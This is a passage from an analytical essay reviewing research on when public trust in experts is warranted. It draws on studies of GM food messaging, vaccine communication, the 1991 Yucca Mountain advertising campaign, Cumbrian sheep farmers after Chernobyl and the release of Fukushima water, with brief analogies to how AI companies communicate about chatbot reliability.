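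Trust in scientists was linked to acceptance more consistently than knowledge was. On all six issues, people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its conclusions, whatever their politics or education. For GM food, each step up the trust scale was linked to about 55% higher odds of being willing to eat it. Each additional correct answer on the science quiz was linked to about 10% higher odds, but this result was too uncertain to meet the researchers' threshold. Drummond and Fischhoff chose issues on which they could take the scientific consensus as correct, so they could not test whether people who trust scientists would notice when scientists were wrong.

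None of these surveys can establish that knowledge changes attitudes. People who already like science may read more about it and so learn more. A good teacher or a scientist in the family could increase both knowledge and approval. Allum and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and schooling, but researchers can't adjust for every influence of this kind, and the study avoided any claim about cause. Testing the effect of an explanation requires giving it to some people and not to others.

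### Giving people information about GM food

In a study published in 2000, Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues gave participants in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom either balanced, general information about GM food or information about a particular product, a yoghurt or a beer. The researchers attributed the information to a consumers' association, an industry association or the European Commission. They then looked at participants' attitudes and whether they chose GM or conventional products.

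The information made people less willing to accept GM food, though it did not change their attitudes. The researchers' explanation was that even balanced information activated attitudes people already held, so that they acted on them. Someone who dislikes the idea of GM food might otherwise pick up a yoghurt without thinking about genes. A label on the product was unlikely to activate those attitudes by itself.

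Frewer and colleagues expected their results to hold only where people had already made up their minds, as many Europeans had by then. Information might have a different effect in a country new to the debate. The researchers' measures of attitude and choice also can't show whether people learned nothing from the material or learned a good deal and still didn't want the yoghurt. The chain from explanation to warranted trust breaks at understanding in the first case and at a later step in the second.

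*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) used data from 1,405 consumers in the same four countries to examine whether people accept a technology because they trust those who promote and regulate it, or trust those people because they already like the technology. Information again had little effect on attitudes, however the researchers presented it. The paper concludes that attitudes came before trust, and that people judged a source's motives by what they already thought about GM food.

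Agreement is a poor basis for warranted trust, because people who trust whoever agrees with them will trust an honest regulator and a dishonest one equally if both say the same thing.

Other evidence gives trust a larger role. Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003) compared attitudes to biotechnology in Europe and the United States. They attributed the differences to patterns of trust, especially to how much more people trusted some of the actors in the debate than others. Differences in knowledge or education did not seem to be responsible. A comparison between countries can't show which came first, and attitudes may have shaped trust there too. But the experiment is also limited, because reading one text is unlikely to undo an opinion of industry or government formed over years. Trust could still shape attitudes over a longer time than an experiment lasts.

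Later work suggests that a message's effect depends heavily on who receives it. The American Marketing Association's *Changing the Mind of an Anti-GM Consumer* summarises a 2019 paper by Nguyen Pham and Naomi Mandel. People who were mildly against GM food tended to accept various messages in its favour. Strong opponents became more opposed, and they reacted as badly to a message that GM food was safe as to one that it was unsafe. Messages made no significant difference to people who already liked GM food. The average effect across all three groups could easily be near zero, which may partly explain why earlier campaigns seemed to do nothing.

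Strong opponents responded better to messages about benefits, such as that a GM food was more nutritious than ordinary food. This finding is useful for marketing, but less so for building warranted trust. These people objected because they thought the food was a danger to health, and a message about nutrition gives them no reason to think it is safe. If the message persuades them anyway, it would presumably also persuade them to accept a food that really was dangerous.

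### Teaching the science

Telling people that GM food is safe is different from teaching them how scientists make it. McPhetres and colleagues (2019), whose work Lab Manager reports, tested whether consumers would change their minds if they understood the underlying science better. After learning about the science of genetic modification for five weeks, students in their experiment viewed GM food more favourably, were more willing to eat it and thought it less risky.

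It is hard to say why this worked when the European materials had failed, because so much differed. The students had five weeks of lessons, not a page or two of information. They were used to learning from people who knew more than they did, and most had probably never cared much about GM food, so they had fewer prior opinions to defend than European shoppers around 2000. They may also have guessed what answers their teachers hoped for.

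The content may have mattered as well. Some fears about GM food rest on a specific mistake, such as the belief that only modified tomatoes contain genes. A genetics lesson corrects that mistake directly, so someone who was worried about eating genes has less reason to worry. This would fit the surveys, in which acceptance of GM food was associated with knowledge of genetics but hardly at all with general scientific knowledge. Explaining how AI works could help in the same way when people's doubts rest on a mistake about the mechanism. It would help less with judging whether a chatbot's legal advice is correct, since people who know how the chatbot produces text still have to find out how often it gets the law right.

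The fall in perceived risk comes closest to measuring accuracy in this experiment, because it brought students nearer to the experts' view. The other two outcomes are forms of approval. Even the change in perceived risk shows only that students moved in the right direction, which on this question was always toward lower perceived risk.

A better test would include a GM food that deserved rejection, such as the soybean with a Brazil nut gene that a seed company abandoned in the 1990s after tests showed it could cause reactions in people with nut allergies. Researchers could describe that soybean to students along with several approved crops, giving the test results for each but not the regulators' decisions. Students who had learned to judge GM food would accept the approved crops and reject the soybean, while those who had only learned to like GM food would accept everything. Asking only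 about GM food in general would not reveal this difference.

### Labels in Vermont

In July 2016 Vermont became the first US state to enforce a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared how opposition to GM food changed in Vermont and in the rest of the country, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%. Food companies had long argued that compulsory labels would frighten shoppers, who would take "produced with genetic engineering" as a warning.

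The comparison accounts for anything that changed opinion nationwide, but not for events peculiar to Vermont, which had argued about labelling for years. Congress overrode the state's law within weeks, but by then some large companies had put the labels on their products nationwide, so shoppers elsewhere saw them too. If labels do reduce opposition, the difference between Vermont and other states would therefore understate their effect. One small state is a limited basis for generalising, but the result does count against the prediction that labels would cause alarm. It also fits the European finding that a label by itself was unlikely to activate people's existing attitudes.

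Reading a label does not teach people genetics, so a better understanding of the science is unlikely to explain the change. People may have felt more in control once they could avoid GM food. They may have noticed the label on foods they had eaten for years without harm, or thought better of companies that no longer seemed to be hiding something. Eating a food for years without harm is weak evidence that it is safe, since some harms take a long time to appear. The other two reactions could have made people more comfortable with any labelled ingredient, including a harmful one.

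Unlike general information about GM food, the labels let shoppers tell GM products from others and act on their own opinions. But they did not separate harmful GM food from harmless, so the Brazil nut soybean would have carried the same wording as a harmless GM soybean. A notice that an answer comes from AI has the same limitation, because it appears on both right and wrong answers.

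## Vaccine messages: correcting beliefs and admitting harms

Unlike the researchers who gave Europeans information about GM food, vaccine researchers usually ask about beliefs and decisions separately, so they can tell when a message changes one but not the other. Some also ask how much people trust the health authorities behind a message, and that trust can rise while willingness to get vaccinated falls.

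### Correcting a belief without changing the decision

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested four ways of promoting the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on a representative sample of 1,759 US parents. They measured each parent's attitude to vaccines, then about twelve days later randomly assigned the parents to five groups. One group read a correction of the claim that the vaccine causes autism, a second read a description of the three diseases, a third read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, and a fourth saw photographs of sick children. A comparison group read about feeding birds. The first three messages came almost word for word from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, but the researchers didn't tell parents this.

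The correction cut the odds of parents agreeing that some vaccines cause autism by about 45%. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes, the estimated share who strongly agreed fell from 8.9% to 5.1%. But in that same third, the share who said they were very likely to give a future child the vaccine also fell, from 70% to 45%. No message made any group more willing to vaccinate. The photographs increased belief in the autism link, and the mother's story made parents think serious side effects were more likely.

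Nyhan and colleagues suggest that parents who lost one reason for doubt defended their existing attitude by thinking of other reasons. The researchers didn't ask parents what other reasons came to mind, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Frewer and colleagues explained the effect of balanced information about GM food in much the same way.

These parents were more undecided than opposed. Their average attitude was at the exact midpoint of the scale, and most of those who read about birds said they were very likely to vaccinate. The comparison also rests on only about 120 parents per group and a single question about a hypothetical child.

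A correction backfires when it strengthens the belief or reluctance it was meant to weaken. Later studies have mostly failed to find this effect. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) gave the same CDC passage to parents in an online sample of 585, and intentions to vaccinate did not fall. But belief in the autism link did not fall either, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when parents give up that belief. The passage slightly reduced parents' fear of serious side effects, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Only 38 parents had clearly negative attitudes, too few to rule out backfire among committed opponents.

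Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated an experiment from Pluviano and colleagues' *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017). Among the original 120 participants, those who read a list of vaccine myths next to the facts believed the myths more a week later. Ecker and colleagues used the same list with 380 people in the UK and asked several questions about each belief instead of one. No message strengthened false beliefs or vaccine hesitancy, either immediately or after a week. The list weakened false beliefs, most clearly straight after people read it, but left hesitancy unchanged. Kathryn Haglin's 2017 replication of a flu vaccine study, summarised in *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, also found no backfire effect.

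Backfire therefore seems to be rare, or at least hard to reproduce, and fear of it is a poor reason to leave false claims uncorrected. These trials repeatedly show improved beliefs without a greater intention to vaccinate. Many participants already meant to vaccinate (intention averaged 5.06 out of 6 in the experiment by Reavis and colleagues), which left little room for improvement. But the most hesitant third of participants in Ecker's experiment did have room, and the list made them less worried about side effects, at least at first, without making them more willing to vaccinate.

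The simplest explanation is that the decision didn't depend on the belief. A parent can stop believing in the autism link and still think measles is too rare to worry about, or distrust the company that makes the vaccine. Similarly, an educator may correct the most famous mistake about a technology when few people were acting on it.

### Explaining how vaccines work

Experiments that explain a mechanism have had mixed results. One such mechanism is herd immunity. As more people in a community get a vaccine, the disease spreads less easily, which protects people who can't have the vaccine. *Social nudges for vaccination* describes an online experiment by Betsch and colleagues with 2,107 adults in seven countries, in which explaining herd immunity made people more willing to vaccinate. The explanation seems to work best when it stresses the benefit to others and shows the effect in pictures.

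This explanation of herd immunity gives people a reason to get vaccinated, because those who had thought of vaccination as a private matter learn that it protects their neighbours. It could also discourage a selfish reader, since, as *Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild* points out, unvaccinated people benefit from their neighbours' vaccinations too.

An explanation of how mRNA vaccines work is closer to an explanation of how a chatbot works. These vaccines carry instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Witus and Larson (2022), in *A randomized controlled trial of a video intervention*, showed US adults an eight-minute animation about these vaccines in February 2021. Viewers who heard a male narrator were more willing to be vaccinated than people who saw no video. When a female narrator read the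 same script over the same pictures, the average increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Conservatives who heard her were less likely than other conservatives to say they would probably or definitely get the vaccine.

Understanding the mechanism probably wasn't the only thing that changed viewers' minds, because the narrator's voice made a difference even though viewers rated the teaching equally good in both versions. The video also included claims that the vaccines were safe and effective and that vaccination protects others, any of which could have persuaded viewers. Witus and Larson dropped viewers who failed an attention check or left early, but couldn't apply the same filter to people who had seen no video. The remaining viewers may therefore have been more conscientious and more willing to be vaccinated anyway.

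Performance information has had small effects or none. In *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, detailed information that included trial results made no significant difference to 2,097 UK participants' beliefs about the vaccines' effectiveness, worry about side effects or intention to be vaccinated. *Meta-summaries effective for improving awareness and understanding of COVID-19 vaccine safety research* compared summaries of the safety research with a CDC web page among 863 unvaccinated people. Those who saw the summaries were more likely to say the research showed the vaccines to be safer than they had thought. The text they saw accounted for about 3% of the variation in those answers and less than 1% of the variation in how trustworthy they found the information.

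As in the GM food studies, nobody in these experiments learned about a product they should have refused, though a suitable one existed. In 2021 the German company CureVac reported that its mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was only 48% effective in a large trial, and it later withdrew the vaccine from the approval process. An animation about how mRNA vaccines work would have described CureVac's vaccine about as well as the two that succeeded, so viewers could have understood all of it and still had no way to tell which vaccine to take.

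### Admitting a vaccine's harms

Health authorities often fear that people will refuse a vaccine if they hear about its drawbacks. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found that this fear is partly justified. Their experiments compared vague reassurance with open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust in the authorities and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

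In April 2021, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues showed unvaccinated UK adults under 50 either a persuasive or a balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines (*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, 2022). The persuasive text, based on a National Health Service web page, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced text gave trial results and the frequency of side effects. It also described what scientists didn't yet know, such as how long immunity would last, and presented vaccination as the reader's choice.

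On average, readers found the two texts about equally trustworthy (5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one) and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. But people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text and its producers more, and argued with it less in their heads. The most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

Kerr and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 1,034 people on whether the UK should build a new nuclear power station, a question that divided opinion more evenly. This time, readers of the balanced text had more trust on average than readers of the persuasive text, by 0.17 standard deviations for the information and 0.20 for its producers. But readers of the persuasive text were more in favour of the power station. No group went without a text, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive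 text increased support, the balanced one reduced it, or both.

Admitting a product's harms can lower trust in the product while raising trust in the person who admits them, because the admission is evidence about both. When a doctor mentions a drug's side effects, the patient learns that the drug has risks and that the doctor is willing to disclose them. The patient may reasonably refuse the drug and go back to the same doctor. A survey question about "trust in vaccines" could easily fail to distinguish these two kinds of trust.

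Trust in experts can also change while decisions stay the same. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025), a study by researchers in Germany, used real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic, some of which had turned out to be mostly right and others mostly wrong. In a preliminary test, people who read the correct statements trusted science more than people who read the mistaken ones, by 0.74 standard deviations. This large effect is sensible because it follows the experts' record. But in the main experiment, the researchers found no evidence that raising or lowering trust this way changed people's intentions to protect their health.

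Openness reduced acceptance in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues but not in Kerr's on vaccines. One likely reason is that Kerr's text had less bad news to disclose. Petersen's participants read about a vaccine's bad features, while Kerr's balanced text described vaccines with excellent trial results and mostly mild side effects. Kerr and colleagues stress that the effect on decisions will depend on which risks and benefits a message contains. If this explanation is right, readers were behaving as warranted trust requires, because an honest account should put people off a poor vaccine and leave them willing to take a good one.

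Admitting uncertainty can also protect a speaker when later information conflicts with what they said. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 UK adults read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and then conflicting information. Half read an announcement that sounded certain, and the rest read one that sounded uncertain. Those who read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to be vaccinated fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations.

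Stedtnitz and colleagues found something similar in December 2020 with 2,165 participants. Giving a range instead of a single figure for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people doubt the statistics or want the vaccine less. When the results were later worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence. This too is reasonable, because a result inside the stated range doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

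Some people who distrust vaccines blame a lack of candour. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 61% said that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. People sometimes misjudge why they believe things, and they may prefer to blame hidden risks than to admit a fear of needles. Still, the complaint matches what the experiments found among sceptics.

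### When official US advice changed

Americans' trust in the CDC has fallen since 2025, while federal health agencies were changing their advice. Early in 2026 the Trump administration reduced the number of vaccines recommended for all children. Within weeks, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found trust in the CDC at its lowest since the pandemic. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults that spring by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. In July, KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reported that 56% had little or no confidence in the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration to advise on childhood vaccine schedules. In September, only 26% rated the CDC excellent or good, down from 66% in 2003, according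 to Adkins's *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (2026).

If the new advice was less well supported than the old, we would expect warranted trust to fall. Some details fit this interpretation. People didn't turn against all health agencies equally: 70% still trusted their local agency's recommendations and 66% their state's. They didn't give up on vaccines either. The share calling childhood vaccines very safe fell from 63% to 57%, still above the 54% of 2019, and in October KFF's 2026 update on vaccine views found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. People also approved of some advice from the new federal leadership, and 90% favoured its recommendation to limit sugar and highly processed food. They had probably heard that advice before, but the new source didn't lead them to reject it.

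Party differences suggest the opposite. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (2026) found in the Harvard poll that Republicans were the only group whose trust in the CDC had risen, from 63% to 67%. A rise that small could be due to chance. But if Republicans are about a third of adults, trust among everyone else must have roughly halved, from a little over 80% to a little over 40%. Both groups saw the same agency make the same changes, so if the advice got worse, Republicans' trust should have fallen too.

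Some of the others may not have been judging the evidence. Many Democrats might have stopped trusting an agency run by their opponents no matter what it recommended. Their distrust would then be correct only by luck, and it would persist even if the agency's advice improved. Political allegiance probably explains most of the gap between the parties, but we can't tell from these polls how much of the overall fall in trust it explains.

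A better test would ask people about several recommendations from the same agency, some well supported and some not, without telling them which had changed. The results may be disappointing, because about half of parents in the October KFF poll wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. President Trump had just ordered changes of that kind, including splitting the MMR vaccine into three injections. Many parents may therefore distrust the CDC and still agree with a poorly supported change.

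### Honest and selective candour

The experiments give authorities good reason to be open about harms. Openness did not reduce trust in them on average, and it increased trust among the people who doubted them most. But the researchers wrote the balanced texts in good faith, and nobody compared them with balanced-sounding texts from a dishonest source. A company's leaflet could admit that its vaccine causes sore arms but not mention that it can also cause a heart condition. The admission would make the leaflet look honest, and on the evidence so far, readers would probably trust the company more.

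Researchers could test this by giving people texts from two manufacturers that admit the same number of drawbacks, with one text leaving out a serious risk reported in the published trial results. If trust rose for both manufacturers, readers would be responding to the candid style, even when the text left out a serious risk. Kerr and colleagues tested only messages in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, so it isn't known whether people would trust a balanced text more than a persuasive one that argued against either.

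The experiments on uncertainty come closer to testing warranted trust because participants later saw whether new information conflicted with what the government had told them. When it did, a government that had sounded too sure lost trust. Candour is better evidence of honesty when the speaker could be caught exaggerating, which requires a claim precise enough to be wrong. An AI company's warning that its chatbot can make mistakes is true of every chatbot, reliable or not. A company that publishes an error rate outsiders can check is more likely to be caught if its claim is wrong.

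## Nuclear power: facts from a distrusted source

In 1991 the American nuclear industry tried to persuade Nevadans that it would be safe to bury the country's most radioactive waste in their state. Most Nevadans trusted neither the industry nor the government department in charge, so the campaign is a useful case for studying what technical facts achieve when listeners doubt the speaker.

### The Nevada campaign

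From 1987, Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, was the only candidate site for a high-level nuclear waste repository. Most scientists thought the risks were acceptably small, and *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman) quotes one who called the waste a "non-risk". About three quarters of Nevadans opposed the site, and in 1989 the state legislature made it illegal to store such waste in Nevada. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans. Their willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the repository safely.

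The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, planned to spend $8.7 million over three years on changing the minds of the project's opponents. *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991), an article in the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, quoted the confidential plan after a utility executive leaked it. Advertising would first move opponents into "the undecided camp", where they would be more receptive to facts. It would also provide "air cover" for politicians who wanted to discuss the project's benefits.

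Stauber and Rampton (1995) describe the television ads in *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste*. Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster, narrated them. One showed a train ramming a truck at high speed to demonstrate that a waste container would survive the crash. In others, government scientists explained that the waste would not explode.

Opposition hardly changed. The firm Decision Research polled more than 500 Nevadans about three weeks into the campaign (Reno Gazette-Journal, *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project*, 1991). Mushkatel and Pijawka interviewed 701 people in the Las Vegas area the next summer (*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions*, 1992). The anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994) reported a third poll.

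| Poll | Opposed to the site | Ads had a positive effect | Ads had a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, autumn 1991 | 74% | under 15% | 32% |
| Las Vegas area, summer 1992 | 74% | 3% | almost 41% |
| Nevada, 1994 | 69% | 10% | almost 30% |

The 1992 poll asked whether the ads had changed people's trust in the plans, and the other two asked about support for the site. In the 1991 poll, nearly half of those who had seen the ads said they didn't believe them.

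People's reports of how an ad affected them are weak evidence. Someone who was already opposed may say the ads made them "less supportive" because the ads annoyed them. If a third of Nevadans had really become less supportive, opposition should have risen, and it didn't. The pollsters also weren't neutral, because they had worked for the state government, which was fighting the project. Decision Research had done surveys for a state agency, such as Flynn, Mertz and Slovic's *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey*, and Mushkatel and Pijawka wrote their report for the same agency. An official on the federal project pointed to a university poll in which Nevadans worried about the risks but had confidence in the experts. But none of these polls suggests that the ads won many people over.

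The leak made matters worse. The industry group's vice-president had testified on television that the campaign was strictly "to inform and educate the public". Reporters contrasted this with the leaked plan, which included hiring local journalists to present the industry's side. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied the sportscaster as "Ron Ditto", who was "trading in your respect for much-needed dollars". A restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the crash tests. The industry group eventually gave up the campaign.

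*The Nevada initiative* (1993), by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz of Decision Research, gives three reasons why the campaign failed. Its managers misunderstood what the dispute was about. They tried to manipulate opinion in secret and were found out. Most importantly, they lacked the public trust they needed to talk credibly about the risks.

Nevadans had good reason to give the ads little weight. The industry needed somewhere to put its waste, so it would probably have run similar ads whether or not the mountain was suitable. Even if the ads were accurate in every detail, viewers could have learned very little about the site from them. An AI company's explanation of why its model is safe has the same weakness if the company would have published it whether or not the model was safe. The crash test was also irrelevant to anyone who mainly worried about whether the mountain would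 contain the waste for thousands of years, or whether the government would admit a leak.

KNPR's *Risk and Trust* (2002) reported that a large majority of Nevadans believed the project would go ahead whatever the scientists concluded. People who believe this have little reason to be reassured by a favourable scientific report, because they would expect one in any case.

Nevadans were more open to information from other sources. In Mushkatel and Pijawka's survey, 46% said they were likely to change their view of the risk if a neutral source said it was lower than they thought. Only 33% said so about information from the Department of Energy. The questions were hypothetical, and the one about the department didn't specify whether the news was good or bad. But people also trusted information about the site more from university scientists than from the federal government, with average ratings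 of 6.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 10.

After two years of study, a task force set up by the Energy Secretary concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational". Distrust can also be useful. SciPod (2023), summarising articles edited by Markku Lehtonen, notes that nuclear expertise is concentrated in small, closed groups of insiders. From 1985, Nevada had its own agency monitoring the federal project. This gave residents a second opinion from people who had no stake in approving the site, though they did have a political interest in rejecting it.

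### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In the English county of Cumbria, experts misjudged the effects of fallout from the Chernobyl accident, and the farmers they were advising could see it. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto the hills. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. The ban, which scientists expected to last three weeks, became indefinite. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) reported interviews with the farmers. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

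The scientists were wrong about the soil. Their model came from studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically. On clay, lambs would eat contaminated grass once, and the rest of the caesium would stay in the ground. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium remains mobile, so plants kept taking it up through their roots and lambs kept eating it.

The mistake hurt farmers who followed the scientists' advice to hold on to their lambs because contamination would soon fall. They used up scarce grazing, and some lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the set period.

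The farmers couldn't have corrected the soil chemistry, but they knew much more about sheep than the officials, one of whom expected sheep to eat straw. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew the flocks would strip the little grass there was within days, which would damage the next year's breeding. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would stop them taking in caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition if penned, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

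So the farmers judged the experts on the subject they could check, which is sensible when people can't check the rest. But someone who knows nothing about fodder may still measure radiation correctly. Many farmers came to believe that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex, rather than from Chernobyl. Scientists replied that the isotope mixture ruled this out. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample.

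Scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest had come from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The scientists who had cleared Sellafield completely were therefore wrong, as were the farmers who blamed it for all the caesium.

When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many of them talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. He didn't see this as an answer at first, but a history of concealment is good evidence about whether to believe a denial, especially for people who can't test it themselves. It is less useful for telling a true denial from a false one, since the farmers would probably have doubted both. Their distrust was well founded about forecasts and sheep, but less so about the source of the caesium.

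Wynne explains the dispute as a threat to the farmers' identity as specialists, whose knowledge the scientists didn't recognise. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Woolly thinking in the field*) was sceptical of this interpretation. A simpler explanation is that the scientists made confident predictions that failed and didn't admit their mistakes. One farmers' representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" This explanation would also fit the vaccine experiments in which a government that had sounded certain lost more trust when conflicting news arrived.

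A comparison with farmers whose restrictions were lifted early could have helped to decide between these explanations. The restrictions initially covered about 500 Cumbrian farms, and about 350 of them were released within three months. If the farmers released early had met the same arrogance but trusted the scientists more, the failed forecasts would be the more likely cause of the other farmers' distrust.

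### Trust where knowledge is low

Few people can assess the risks of nuclear waste or caesium for themselves, so it would make sense for them to rely on their opinion of whoever is in charge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. Where people felt they knew little, those with more trust saw much less risk and more benefit, but where they felt knowledgeable, trust had no significant link to either judgement.

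A much larger study did not replicate this result, which had been encouraging for educators because it suggested that people who learn about a technology can judge it without having to trust the authorities. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities more again saw less risk, but this time the link was slightly stronger for hazards they felt they knew well. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.18 standard deviations for those hazards, and 0.15 for hazards they felt they knew little about. The difference is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction from the original finding, even when the researchers used the original method of analysis.

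Pauer and colleagues found some signs that a lack of control matters more than a lack of knowledge. Trust was slightly more closely linked to perceived risk when people felt they had little control over a hazard. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be tested again, but it is plausible. A geologist living in Las Vegas might understand Yucca Mountain well and still depend on the Department of Energy to report its findings there honestly and run the site carefully.

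Both studies asked people to rate their own knowledge, and such ratings are often inaccurate. Real expertise could therefore still make people less dependent on trust. Someone who could check the department's data would have less need to trust the department, but few courses for the public teach anything close to that skill.

*A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) summarises decades of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. Knowledge and honesty are good reasons to believe someone about nuclear waste, but similarity is not. The Nevada campaign hired a well-liked local sportscaster, apparently to win trust for reasons unrelated to waste, and if this had worked, it would have worked equally well for a dangerous site.

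### Losing trust and gaining it

Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), argued that conflicts over risk stem more from distrust than from public ignorance, and that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He based the second claim on a survey in which students rated how invented news reports about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news affected their ratings much more than good news did.

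Real events can have this effect too, and years without such events don't make the news. On 29 June 1992, while Mushkatel and Pijawka's interviewers were still telephoning people in Las Vegas, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. The share of people giving the site the highest risk rating rose from 33% to 38.5%, and to 51% when the question mentioned the earthquake.

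This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and you think your local operator is equally likely to be either. After a year without incidents, the probability that it is careful rises only from 50% to about 52%, because most careless operators would have had a quiet year too. If there is an incident instead, the probability falls to about 9%, and the operator would then need about 24 quiet years to get back to 50%. Warranted trust in the safety of something that rarely fails should therefore grow slowly and drop sharply after a failure.

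Later studies found that the effect of news also depends on what people thought beforehand. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry had less trust than others after both good and bad news. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations* (2008) reports a similar pattern among nurses. Good news about risk raised trust only among those who already had a lot of it, and bad news lowered trust among those who already had little.

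This second pattern is harder to defend. It is sensible to ignore good news from an organisation you distrust, as many Nevadans did. But people who dismiss good news from every source will go on distrusting an organisation after it has reformed, and people who trust an organisation and dismiss its failures will go on trusting it after it gets worse. Researchers could find out which kind of distrust people have by giving them the same good inspection result from either the operator or an outside inspector. Reasonable sceptics would respond more to the result when it came from the inspector.

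### Rising support for nuclear power

In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% in 2025. Changes in public understanding of reactors are an unlikely explanation, because Americans would have had to lose much of their knowledge after 2010 and then regain it. The 2011 Fukushima accident probably contributed to the fall, but energy prices fit the timing better. Oil and gas were cheap when support was lowest, and support grew after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine raised prices. Concern about climate change and growing demand for electricity may also have increased support.

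If so, people may now want nuclear power more without thinking it is any safer, and their trust in those who run it may not have changed.

The Japanese and South Korean publics responded very differently to Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. Japan began the release in August 2023, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. In a joint poll by the newspapers *Yomiuri Shimbun* and *Hankook Ilbo* that May, 60% of Japanese respondents supported the plan, while 84% of South Koreans opposed it. Knowledge of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that remains in the water, probably doesn't explain so large a gap. South Koreans had historical reasons to distrust the Japanese government, and they would share any risk to the sea without Japan's benefit of emptying its storage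 tanks.

The record of the plant's operator, TEPCO, also justified some distrust. In 2018 it admitted that most of the water it had treated still contained other radioactive substances above the limits for release and would need treating again. Someone who had believed its earlier assurances would have been wrong about the water then in the tanks, even if the water it eventually released was safe.

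### The case for technical knowledge

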